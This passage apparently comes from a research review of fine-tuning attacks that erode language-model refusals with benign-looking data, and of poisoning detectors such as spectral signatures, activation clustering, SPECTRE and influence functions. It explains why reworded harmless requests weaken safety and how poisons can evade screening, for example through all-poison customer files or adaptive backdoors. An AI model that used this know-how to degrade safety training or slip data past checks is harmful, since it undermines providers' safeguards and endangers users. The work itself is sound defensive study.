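The first experiment inserted one, two or four safety-sensitive words into ordinary requests and kept the original harmless answers. The words went at the start, at the end, or in scattered positions. For a given number of words, all three versions used the same ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the altered requests before training, and then its attack success rate on AdvBench after training, measured by a phrase search.

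| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100%, then 13% | 81%, then 9% | 100%, then 17% |
| End | 72%, then 9% | 64%, then 6% | 94%, then 5% |
| Scattered | 33%, then 11% | 43%, then 32% | 91%, then 69% |

The initial refusal rate alone poorly predicted the damage from training. With four words at the end, the model initially refused 94% of the requests, and the attack success rate after training was 5%. With four words scattered, those rates were 91% and 69%. Across all nine conditions, the rank correlation between the initial refusal rate and the later attack success rate was only 0.10.

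*Safety Offset Learning* attributes the difference to a shortcut. If the suspicious words always come at the end, the model can fit the training data by learning to ignore the end of the request, which has little effect on how it handles harmful requests without such an ending. When the words are scattered, no simple rule about position works, so the model has to become less inclined to refuse in general.

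This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure shortcuts directly. Scattering words through a sentence also makes it harder to read, which could affect training in other ways. The researchers tried to measure the shortcut by testing how easily a linear classifier could tell the altered requests from the originals, but it did so easily in every condition, so the measure could not predict which conditions caused damage. Each condition had only one training run, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, although the gap between 5% and 69% is too large to dismiss easily.

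In a smaller Llama model, placing the words at the end did cause an early rise in harmful compliance, but refusals largely recovered as training continued. With scattered words, refusals recovered only partly.

### When rewording affects harmful requests

The main experiments in *Safety Offset Learning* used 1,000 requests reworded as whole sentences, so that no inserted word or fixed position could identify them, and again kept the original answers. One request was for the differences between two kinds of malicious program, and its answer was a textbook comparison of viruses and worms. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2% of these requests before training and 1.9% afterward.

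A Gemini model scored each fine-tuned model's replies to AdvBench from 1 to 5. These are the average scores:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples from cleaned Alpaca | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 100 examples selected by He and colleagues' method | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Reworded requests | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

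Fine-tuning on the reworded requests moved the models' scores 30% to 48% of the way from the score for ordinary data to the score for openly harmful data. The reworded requests also did more damage than any other harmless dataset compared on two further tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

The attack success rate makes the damage look larger. After training on the reworded data, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies contained no refusal phrase, but the average score was 2.82, so many replies fell well short of fully helping with the harmful request. The judge also sometimes gave its top score, 5, to fairly mild text. For example, when asked for a fake news story to cause panic, a fine-tuned model wrote an article about global warming that urged governments to cut emissions, and it received a 5.

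Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded examples, compared with 0.6% of the ordinary ones. This is partly because the researchers had already removed the roughly 8.7% of candidates that another filter flagged. The result still shows that a dataset can pass content screening and weaken refusals. The check did not involve human readers, who might find some of the wording odd but would have little reason to call it harmful.

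Rewording alone does not explain the damage. When the researchers paraphrased the requests in the smaller Llama model's training data without trying to provoke refusals, its harmfulness score was 1.27 after 1,000 training steps. With requests designed to provoke refusals, the score was 2.47.

In a more controlled experiment, researchers took 100 ordinary examples and made four versions of each request that differed in how strongly they provoked refusals. They kept the answer the same across versions and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set for the same number of steps.

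| Refused before training | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The original wording gave a score of 1.00. The answers were identical, so their format, length and content can't account for the increase. This is the clearest evidence that training a model to answer requests it used to refuse weakens its refusals more generally. The list effect that He and colleagues found must work differently, since only the answers changed in their test. Each row comes from a single run, however, so the order of the scores is more informative than the differences between them.

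If fine-tuning weakens safety because it changes the model's response from refusing to answering, then training the model to refuse the same reworded requests should not weaken it. The researchers tested this with two sets of refusals, and the attack success rate on AdvBench was zero both times. But the resulting models also refused 100% and 66.5% of ordinary harmless requests, so the result is weak evidence about the cause. The refusals were also far more repetitive than the original answers, and a fair test would need refusals as varied as those answers.

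Training on the original answers had no such side effect. The model refused 3.5% of ordinary requests afterward, compared with 3.0% before.

### Do the weights move in a harmful direction?

*Safety Offset Learning* also compares how different training sets changed the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 reworded examples, the same 100 with their original wording, and two openly harmful datasets.

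Across all entries in one type of weight matrix, the changes from the reworded data had similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 to the changes from the harmful datasets, almost the same as the 0.11 and 0.29 for the original wording. In the 5% of entries where the reworded and original data had produced the most different changes, the similarities were 0.13 and 0.23 for the reworded data, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for the original wording.

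This weakly supports the idea that reworded harmless data and harmful data change the model in the same way. The differences are small, and choosing the entries where the two harmless runs differed most was likely to make those runs look unrelated. The measurements also come from early in training, after one pass through the data.

### Why did the selected examples do so little damage?

In the main comparison, models fine-tuned on examples selected by He and colleagues' method had AdvBench scores between 1.04 and 1.59. He and colleagues had measured averages of 3.8 and 4.0 on the same test with Llama-2.

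Newer models don't fully explain the difference in results. The gradient-matched Alpaca examples that Springer and colleagues used brought Llama-3.2-3B to 3.70, while *Safety Offset Learning* reports 1.20 for the same model. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because *Safety Offset Learning* made more than twice as many passes through the 100 examples as He and colleagues did (300 steps of four examples, compared with 25 steps of 20). The longer training might have let refusals recover, but the comparison can't show whether that happened.

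A more likely reason is which weights were trained. He and colleagues trained all the weights, as did Springer and colleagues in the run that gave 3.70. *Safety Offset Learning* trained only LoRA adapters, on two types of matrix. Guo and colleagues found that 100 Alpaca examples could remove most of a model's refusals when all its weights were trained, but almost none with LoRA.

LoRA doesn't always protect a model, though. Guan and colleagues used it, and their selected examples still weakened the larger Llama-2 models. Zhang and colleagues used it with add-ons on seven types of matrix, and the Dolly selection still pushed Llama-3.1 to 75.8%. Their near-random result for Alpaca suggests that the dataset contributed too, since *Safety Offset Learning* also took its selected examples from Alpaca. The two papers used different judge models, but that is unlikely to turn an average of nearly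 4 into one close to 1.

The reworded requests therefore did more damage than the selected examples under fairly restrictive training. It is unknown whether they would still do more damage if all the weights were trained. The selected examples scored higher in the original experiments than the reworded requests have in any reported run.

### Mixing with ordinary data

To simulate an outsider who controls only part of the training file, Guan and colleagues also added their outliers to 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples. A 1% share of outliers made the model noticeably more harmful than ordinary examples alone did, especially with small batches. They also trained a model on 100 outliers and then on 2,000 ordinary examples. Much of the harmful behavior remained, although it faded faster when the later examples were clinical questions than when they came from Dolly.

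The reworded requests were easier to dilute with ordinary examples from the same source. *Safety Offset Learning* reports these attack success rates for Llama-3.2-3B after training on 1,000 examples in total:

| Share of reworded requests | Attack success rate | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

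Other kinds of data diluted the effect much less. When the researchers kept all 1,000 reworded requests and added 2,000 dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 96%, although only a third of the file was reworded requests. Adding 2,000 arithmetic problems instead lowered it to 56%. The harmfulness scores fell to 1.90 with the summaries and 1.53 with the arithmetic, so the added data made the replies less harmful even where it didn't restore refusals.

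The two tests differ in the number of reworded requests and in the kind of ordinary data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so the difference in number could explain the contrasting results. Ordinary Alpaca examples may also counteract the reworded requests better because the two are more alike. An outsider who can add only a few reworded requests to a varied instruction dataset would probably achieve little, but a customer doesn't face that limit.

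### Training data with unplanned effects

Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure code led to broad misbehavior, which is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

A reviewer who knows programming can find the security flaws in the insecure code, so it does not look benign. Emergent misalignment is therefore at most analogous to the effect of the reworded requests.

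In subliminal learning, the training data looks far more innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on the numbers could acquire the same preference. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also picked up some of its misalignment, though no reader could detect either trait from the numbers.

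The channel seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it worked best at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After one Qwen model learned from a teacher that liked wolves, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals when the prompt matched the one used in training. With an empty prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original 8.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

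These experiments tested simple preferences, so they don't show how robustly misalignment passes from one model to another. But they suggest that subliminal learning and the loss of refusals have different causes, because training all the weights usually makes the loss of refusals worse. *Safety Offset Learning* includes a test inspired by subliminal learning, in which a less strictly aligned model wrote the answers to ordinary requests. Training on these answers gave a harmfulness score of 1.24, half the score from training on the reworded data.

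### How much of feature collision carries over

Only the boundary shift clearly carries over from the image attacks to language models. Training a model on an input it places on one side of a boundary, with a target that belongs on the other side, also changes how it treats other inputs. In the matched datasets, training on harmless requests that the model had refused moved the boundary between refusing and answering, and the shift was larger when the model had refused more of the requests.

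An attacker also seems to need similar knowledge of the target model for this kind of fine-tuning as for image poisoning. Examples that He and colleagues and Guan and colleagues selected using one open model damaged safety behavior in other open models, and image poisons made with substitute networks sometimes worked on an unfamiliar network. None of these transfer tests used a hosted model whose weights the researchers couldn't see.

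Other conditions of the image attacks matter less for chat models. The models lost their refusals even though training changed the layers that produce their representations. The researchers also didn't need to know the target requests in advance. He et al. used ten reference examples about illegal activities, yet the model became more compliant across the varied requests in AdvBench.

The main evidence for a literal collision is He and colleagues' selection by representation, which did the most damage on Alpaca. But that method compared the ends of answers rather than the requests, and the Alpaca examples it ranked highest were all lists. Reformatting random answers as lists did most of the same damage without matching representations. On arithmetic, the examples closest to the harmful ones were the safer ones.

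The reworded requests in *Safety Offset Learning* could still work partly through a collision, since a model may refuse them because it represents them much like harmful requests. Testing this would require two sets of harmless requests that the model refuses equally often, only one of which it represents much like harmful requests. If both sets did the same damage, the refusals alone would explain it. Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues present evidence that fine-tuned models still separate harmful from harmless requests, which already counts against a collision as the main cause.

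## Detectors that look for outliers and clusters

A company that accepts training data from outsiders can try to find and remove the damaging examples before it trains its final model. The best-known tools for this come from 2018 and 2019 research on image classifiers. Most of them target backdoors, which leave a classifier working normally unless the input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker might add a small mark to pictures of planes, label them "bird" and mix them into the training data.

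### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, observed that a network trained on such data represents the marked planes quite differently from the real birds, although both have the same label. The mark is a very reliable sign of "bird," so the network learns to respond to it strongly. Their detector works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poisons.
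2. Take all the examples with one label and record the network's representation $R(x_i)$ of each.
3. Compute the average representation $\bar{R}$ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) along which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
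6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as the largest number of poisons they expect, so a defender has to guess that maximum. Their detector also removes examples from labels that contain no poisons.

The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In 14 of the 16 main tests, ten or fewer poisoned pictures survived the removal step. In the worst case, 57 of 250 survived. Before removal, the network in that test gave the attacker's label to 74.2% of marked pictures. After removal and retraining, it did so for 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

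The same calculation failed on raw pixels because the differences between ordinary pictures are much larger than the change a small mark makes. It still worked on representations when Tran and colleagues made the clean examples more varied by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets."

### Clusters and neighbors

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also trains a network on the untrusted data and examines one label at a time, but it looks for two groups instead of one extreme direction. The method represents each example by its activations in the last hidden layer, compresses these to ten numbers, and splits the examples into two clusters with k-means. K-means assigns each point to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

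K-means always produces two clusters, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The new network mostly gave real examples their original label and poisons the label of the class they came from. A check that takes less compute compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70/30 at worst, whereas classes with 15% poison typically split 85/15.

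Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on handwritten digits with 10% poison. It sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also found every poisoned example in a set of film reviews, where the trigger was a nonsense signature at the end of positive reviews labeled as negative.

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) targets feature collision, which neither of these detectors was designed for. For each training example, deep k-NN finds the $k$ other examples with the most similar representations, and removes the example if its label isn't the most common one among them. A dog picture altered so that its representation resembles a fish's has mostly fish for neighbors, so deep k-NN removes it. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't make up a majority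 of each other's neighbors.

Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 convex-polytope poisons, along with 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean pictures, respectively. In both tests, the representations came from a network pretrained only on clean data, and a defender may not have such a network. Peri and colleagues warn that the method depends on how the poisons cluster, and they did not test it against MetaPoison.

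### Why the share of poisons matters

Spectral signatures depend on the poisons adding enough variance to stand out, and a short calculation shows when they do. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class's examples lies a distance $\delta$ from the rest along some direction, and each group has a variance of 1 along it. The overall average is then $\varepsilon\delta$ from the clean group's center and $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ from the poisoned group's center. The gap between the groups adds

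$$(1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon\delta)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)\delta\big)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance along that direction. Now suppose the class also varies in some unrelated way, such as lighting, with a variance of 2. The detector picks the direction with the most variance, so it finds the poisons only if $1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ is greater than 2.

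| Share of poisons | Distance $\delta$ | Variance along their direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 2.71 | found |
| 5% | 2 | 1.19 | missed |
| 0.25% | 6 | 1.09 | missed |
| 90% | 6 | 4.24 | direction found, but clean examples score highest |
| 100% | 6 | 1.00 | missed |

Activation clustering has much the same weakness. K-means is designed to minimize the variance within its two clusters. Separating the poisons from the rest removes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ of variance, while cutting a bell-shaped group in half along the lighting direction removes $2 \times 2/\pi \approx 1.27$. With 5% poison ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), separating the poisons removes 1.71 at a distance of $\delta = 6$, so k-means favors that split, but only 0.19 at $\delta = 2$, so it favors the lighting split instead. The compression step that Chen and colleagues use can rescale the directions and so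 move this threshold, but the variance removed by separating the poisons still approaches zero as their share does.

Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups whenever $\delta^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, $\sigma^2 = 2$, so with 5% poison the guarantee needs a distance of 15.5, much more than the 6 that was enough in the table. The guarantee is conservative, but it also requires the poisons to be farther away when $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

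Small distances occur in practice, especially when the poisons have correct labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a class of 800 images that included 100 poisons. The method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them was a poison, although a random choice of 135 would have caught about 17. The paper's explanation is that the poisons' representations were barely separate from those of the clean images. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), reports a similar problem for activation clustering when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

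### A few poisons in a large file

If an attacker can add only a fixed number of examples, those examples become harder to detect as the file grows. In a file of 5,000 examples, 250 poisons make up 5%, and in the calculation above the detector finds them if they are at least 4.6 away from the rest. In a file of 100,000, the same 250 make up 0.25% and have to be about 20 away.

This matters more because dilution mostly doesn't make backdoor attacks fail, as Souly and colleagues found. Besides their fine-tuning experiments, they trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a trigger phrase produce gibberish, while 100 were not. In the largest model's training data, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

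It is less clear whether harmless-looking data behaves like this, because in *Safety Offset Learning* ordinary examples from the same source greatly weakened the effect of the reworded requests. An outsider who adds a few such requests to a large file may therefore escape detection but do little damage.

### When the customer supplies the whole file

A customer of a fine-tuning service can poison every example in the file. That leaves no clean group for the poisoned examples to differ from, and the poisoning adds no variance.

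A file that is mostly poison is arguably worse for the defender than one that is all poison. With 90% poison at a distance of 6, the overall average is close to the poisons, so they score about 1.4 on average, while the clean examples score about 30. The detector would then remove clean examples and increase the share of poison in the file. The reworded requests in *Safety Offset Learning* also did the most damage at such high shares, where detectors that rely on poisons being a minority are least useful.

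Chen and colleagues use a size check that flags the smaller cluster as suspect, and they state that this assumes the attacker can't poison more than half of the data. The assumption is reasonable when the attacker is a contractor who contributes some of the examples, but not when the attacker is a customer who writes all of them.

### Tests on language models

Spectral signatures and clustering can work on text and code when there is a trigger. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which spectral signatures detected a large share of fixed and syntactic triggers in simple code models.

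Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested two clustering detectors on question-and-answer data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. The poisoned examples taught the model to add a malicious link to its answer whenever a trigger appeared. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, CUBE, which clusters the model's internal states, found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every test. It also flagged many clean examples, so its F1 score was only 31% to 71%. (F1 reaches 100% only if a detector finds every poisoned example and flags nothing else.) GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, found 89% to 100% of the poisoned examples, with F1 scores of at least 94%.

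Both detectors did worse when poisoned examples made up 5% of the data or less, and their average F1 fell to 50% or below when poisoned examples were the majority. This fits the calculation for both low and high shares of poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each example's gradient separately instead of clustering.

These experiments also show that a detector can sometimes work without classes, since open-ended answers have none. But the poisons all had a trigger and ended in the same way, which made them easier to detect.

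Without a trigger, the results are much weaker. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, poisoned the training data of three small code-writing models by replacing secure answers with insecure ones that did the same job. The requests stayed the same. These are the best F1 scores that each kind of detector reached on any of the models when poisons made up 20% of the data:

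| Detector | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 34% |
| Activation clustering | 40% |
| Pattern-matching scan for insecure code | 70% |

Flagging every example would have scored 33%. Spectral signatures were somewhat more useful than this comparison suggests, because in the best case half of the flagged examples were poisons. On CodeBERT, one of the other models, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisons, far worse than picking at random. One version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples in data that contained no poisons.

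The scan did best because insecure code contains patterns that a program can recognize. A harmless request with an ordinary answer contains no such patterns, so a similar scan would have nothing to match.

### The missing test on refusals

There seems to be no published test of spectral signatures, activation clustering or deep k-NN on harmless-looking data that weakens refusals. Improta's experiment is the closest, but it concerns insecure code rather than refusals, and its models were far smaller than current chat models.

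One reason to expect poor results is the lack of class labels. If the only two labels are "refused" and "answered," every example in a typical file has the second one. Each example's neighbors would then share its label, so Deep k-NN would remove nothing. The other detectors would have to treat the whole file as a single class, although it might contain recipes, code and poems. The "pets" test shows that some extra variety is tolerable, but an instruction dataset is far more varied than a mixture of cats and dogs. If the variance in an unrelated direction were 20 instead of 2, a 5% group of poisons would have to be 20 away from the rest to stand out.

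During training, a model also has less need to separate reworded requests from the rest of the file, because they require the same kind of helpful answer as the other examples. To fit backdoor data, by contrast, it has to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, because the two require different responses.

*Safety Offset Learning* provides some evidence on the other side. Its linear classifier easily distinguished requests with inserted suspicious words from the originals, so the two groups differed consistently. But the classifier learned from examples labeled as altered or original, which a defender wouldn't have, and its success didn't show which alterations were dangerous.

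Damaging examples might also form a cluster for an innocent reason, such as a common format. A detector might well group together the lists that He and colleagues selected from Alpaca, but training data from a customer who wants a model to write shopping lists would form the same kind of cluster.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade activation clustering, though they recommended further work. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean examples separate under a wide range of known image attacks, but showed that an attacker who knows the defense can make a backdoor that works without this separation. A defense's success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will detect an attacker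 who adapts to it.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the difficulty is more basic, because a detector can't distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one without assumptions about what clean data looks like. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the training data, and the resulting classifier tended to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were unusual but plausible, and their labels were correct. A tennis ball worked as a trigger without any change to the data, because it was already associated with one class in the original pictures.

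Some backdoors arise without an attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained examples of these natural backdoors.

This argument applies even more strongly when a model loses refusals by accident. When a model becomes less safe after training on Alpaca, there are no planted examples to find, and the responsible features may be ordinary ones such as list formatting. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one whose examples change the model's predictions most. Their detector used this assumption and worked against a range of standard image backdoors. In an instruction dataset, however, the strongest feature could easily be the style the customer is paying for.

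### Robust estimates and trusted data

Defenders can improve the calculation by first removing ordinary variation. The detector SPECTRE estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics designed to resist contamination, and rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the earlier example, this reduces the lighting variance from 2 to 1. The variance along the poisons' direction stays at 1.19, so that direction now has the largest variance, even with the poisons at a distance of 2.

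The variance estimate has to be robust, because rescaling by the variance of all the data, including the poisons, would make the variance exactly 1 in both directions and hide the poisons completely. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this point for high-dimensional data and gives a case in which filtering without robust rescaling never lowers the share of poisons.

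Even when a detector finds the right direction, it can't fully separate groups that overlap. With 5% poison at a distance of 2, if both groups are bell-shaped, removing the top 7.5% of scores would catch only about half of the poisons, and roughly two thirds of the removed examples would be clean. Robust estimates also can't help when poisons are the majority, because the method would treat them as the normal data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE detected the poisons in some tests with pictures of house numbers but couldn't separate them in CIFAR-10, and concludes that SPECTRE is not reliable against the attack studied.

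Detection is also harder to guarantee for small fine-tuning files. For finite samples, Tran and colleagues' proof requires a number of examples $n$ on the order of $d \log n / \varepsilon$, where $d$ is the length of the representation. With $d = 4096$ and 5% poison ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), that is about a million examples, ignoring constant factors. The detector may work with far fewer, especially if the defender compresses the representations first, but the proof does not cover a file of 1,000.

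A trusted reference set would help when every example in a file is a poison, which is where the other methods fail. If 1,000 examples all lie 2 standard deviations from the reference average, their own average does too, whereas chance would move it by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The provider would easily see that the file was different. But a file of medical records or legal contracts would also be different, so the provider couldn't tell from distance alone which files weaken refusals.

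A provider can use the model from before fine-tuning as a trusted reference, roughly as Chen and colleagues checked a suspect cluster with a network trained without it. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the reworded requests far more often than ordinary ones, so a provider could look for files whose requests the original model refuses unusually often. This check would miss lists and arithmetic, which models rarely refuse, and would flag honest customers who want fewer needless refusals.

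Trusted reference examples can also replace the missing class labels. *DataShield* and the gradient method from He and colleagues both use trusted examples of harmful answers and refusals, and *Follow the Gradient* groups them as methods that score each training example by how likely it is to reduce safety. With these references, a provider can score each example separately, even when the customer has written the whole file, so the damaging examples don't need to be rare or form a cluster.

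## Influence functions and other measures of an example's effect

A provider could measure an example's effect directly by training the model with and without it, then comparing how often the two versions answer harmful requests. Doing this for every example in a file of 1,000 would take 1,001 training runs. An influence function estimates the difference without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

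### The formula, term by term

Suppose a model has finished training on $n$ examples. Let $z$ be one of them, and let $z_{\text{test}}$ be a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the loss on the harmful answer would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

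$\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example $z$. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the model in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The model's weights move less in directions where the curvature is higher, so multiplying by the inverse of $H$ converts the push into the change in the weights. Multiplying by $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ then gives the change in loss on $z_{\text{test}}$. If the influence is negative, extra weight on $z$ makes the harmful answer more probable.

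The formula follows from the average gradient being zero at a minimum of the training loss. Giving $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon \nabla L(z)$ to that average. The model's parameters then shift by $\Delta$ to bring the average gradient back to zero, so $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z) \approx 0$ and $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

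The Hessian can reverse a ranking based on gradients alone. For example, a model might have two weights and a Hessian $H$ with 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the harmful answer's gradient is $(1, 1)$, a training example with gradient $(1, 0)$ has an inner product of 1 with it, and an example with gradient $(0, 0.5)$ has an inner product of 0.5. But their influences are $-0.25$ and $-2$. The second example has eight times the influence because the training loss curves much less sharply in the second weight than in the first.

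The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Fine-tuning a language model usually satisfies neither condition. Koh and Liang tested the formula on an image network that also violated them, adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to keep the calculation stable. The predicted changes in loss had an encouraging correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes after retraining, but the network had only 2,616 weights.

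Damaging examples also tend to act together. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a whole group can move the weights so far that a first-order estimate becomes inaccurate. Near-copies cause a different problem, because deleting one may change almost nothing. If a file contains hundreds of reworded requests that all teach the model to stop refusing, each may have a small influence even though together they do a great deal of damage.

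### Cheaper estimates

With $n$ examples and $p$ weights, computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. For a model with 8 billion weights, the matrix has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries and would take up 128 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Koh and Liang avoided building it by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes a faster approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of much smaller matrices, and applies it to models with up to 52 billion weights.

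TracIn leaves out the Hessian entirely. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up the first-order effect of an example over copies of the model saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(\theta_i, z) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_i, z_{\text{test}})$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the weights in the $i$-th saved copy and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate. The sign convention is the opposite of the influence function's, so a positive score means training on $z$ made the harmful answer more probable. TracIn measures an example's contribution to the total change during training, so it can still detect the example's effect when the data contains near-copies of it. A few saved copies are only a rough record of the training path, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this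 may reduce accuracy.

In a test with deliberately mislabeled pictures, Garima and colleagues ranked each picture by its self-influence, meaning its effect on the model's loss on that same picture. The top fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled pictures, while the top fifth of the influence-function ranking contained less than half. Guan and colleagues later used the same kind of self-influence to select outliers that weaken refusals.

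A provider that screens data before training has only the starting model, so the sum reduces to a single inner product. The remaining obstacle is storage. One gradient from a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing a million gradients would take 16 million gigabytes.

Random projection shortens the gradients while roughly preserving their inner products. Let $R$ be a matrix with $k$ rows of independent random entries, each with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. On average $R^{\top}R$ is the identity matrix, so for two gradients $g$ and $h$,

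$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Rg) \cdot (Rh)\big] = g \cdot h$$

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) presents a layer-by-layer projection that can shrink the gradient of a matrix with 16.8 million weights to a 32-by-32 table. In *LoRIF* (2026), Li, Le and colleagues approximate the table as the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^{\top}$, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The inner product of two such tables is $(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$. The team reports up to 20 times less storage than the earlier method, with equal or better accuracy, on models with up to 70 billion weights.

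### Filtering 939,343 examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy and colleagues at DatologyAI simplified this method further and applied it to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They computed gradients with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and only for its last four blocks of layers. This took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from another public dataset, removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that matched most closely, and named the remainder SafeTulu.

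They then trained four other models on the full dataset and on several filtered versions. The main test used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters which, added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
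| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a judge model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. The rate for Qwen fell by 10.7 percentage points, which is 22% of 47.7%. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 40% in relative terms but by only 4.7 points, and removing random examples lowered it by 2 points.

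In a second test, which led the model toward a harmful subject over several turns of conversation, success rates fell by 3 to 7 points. The models' scores on ability tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

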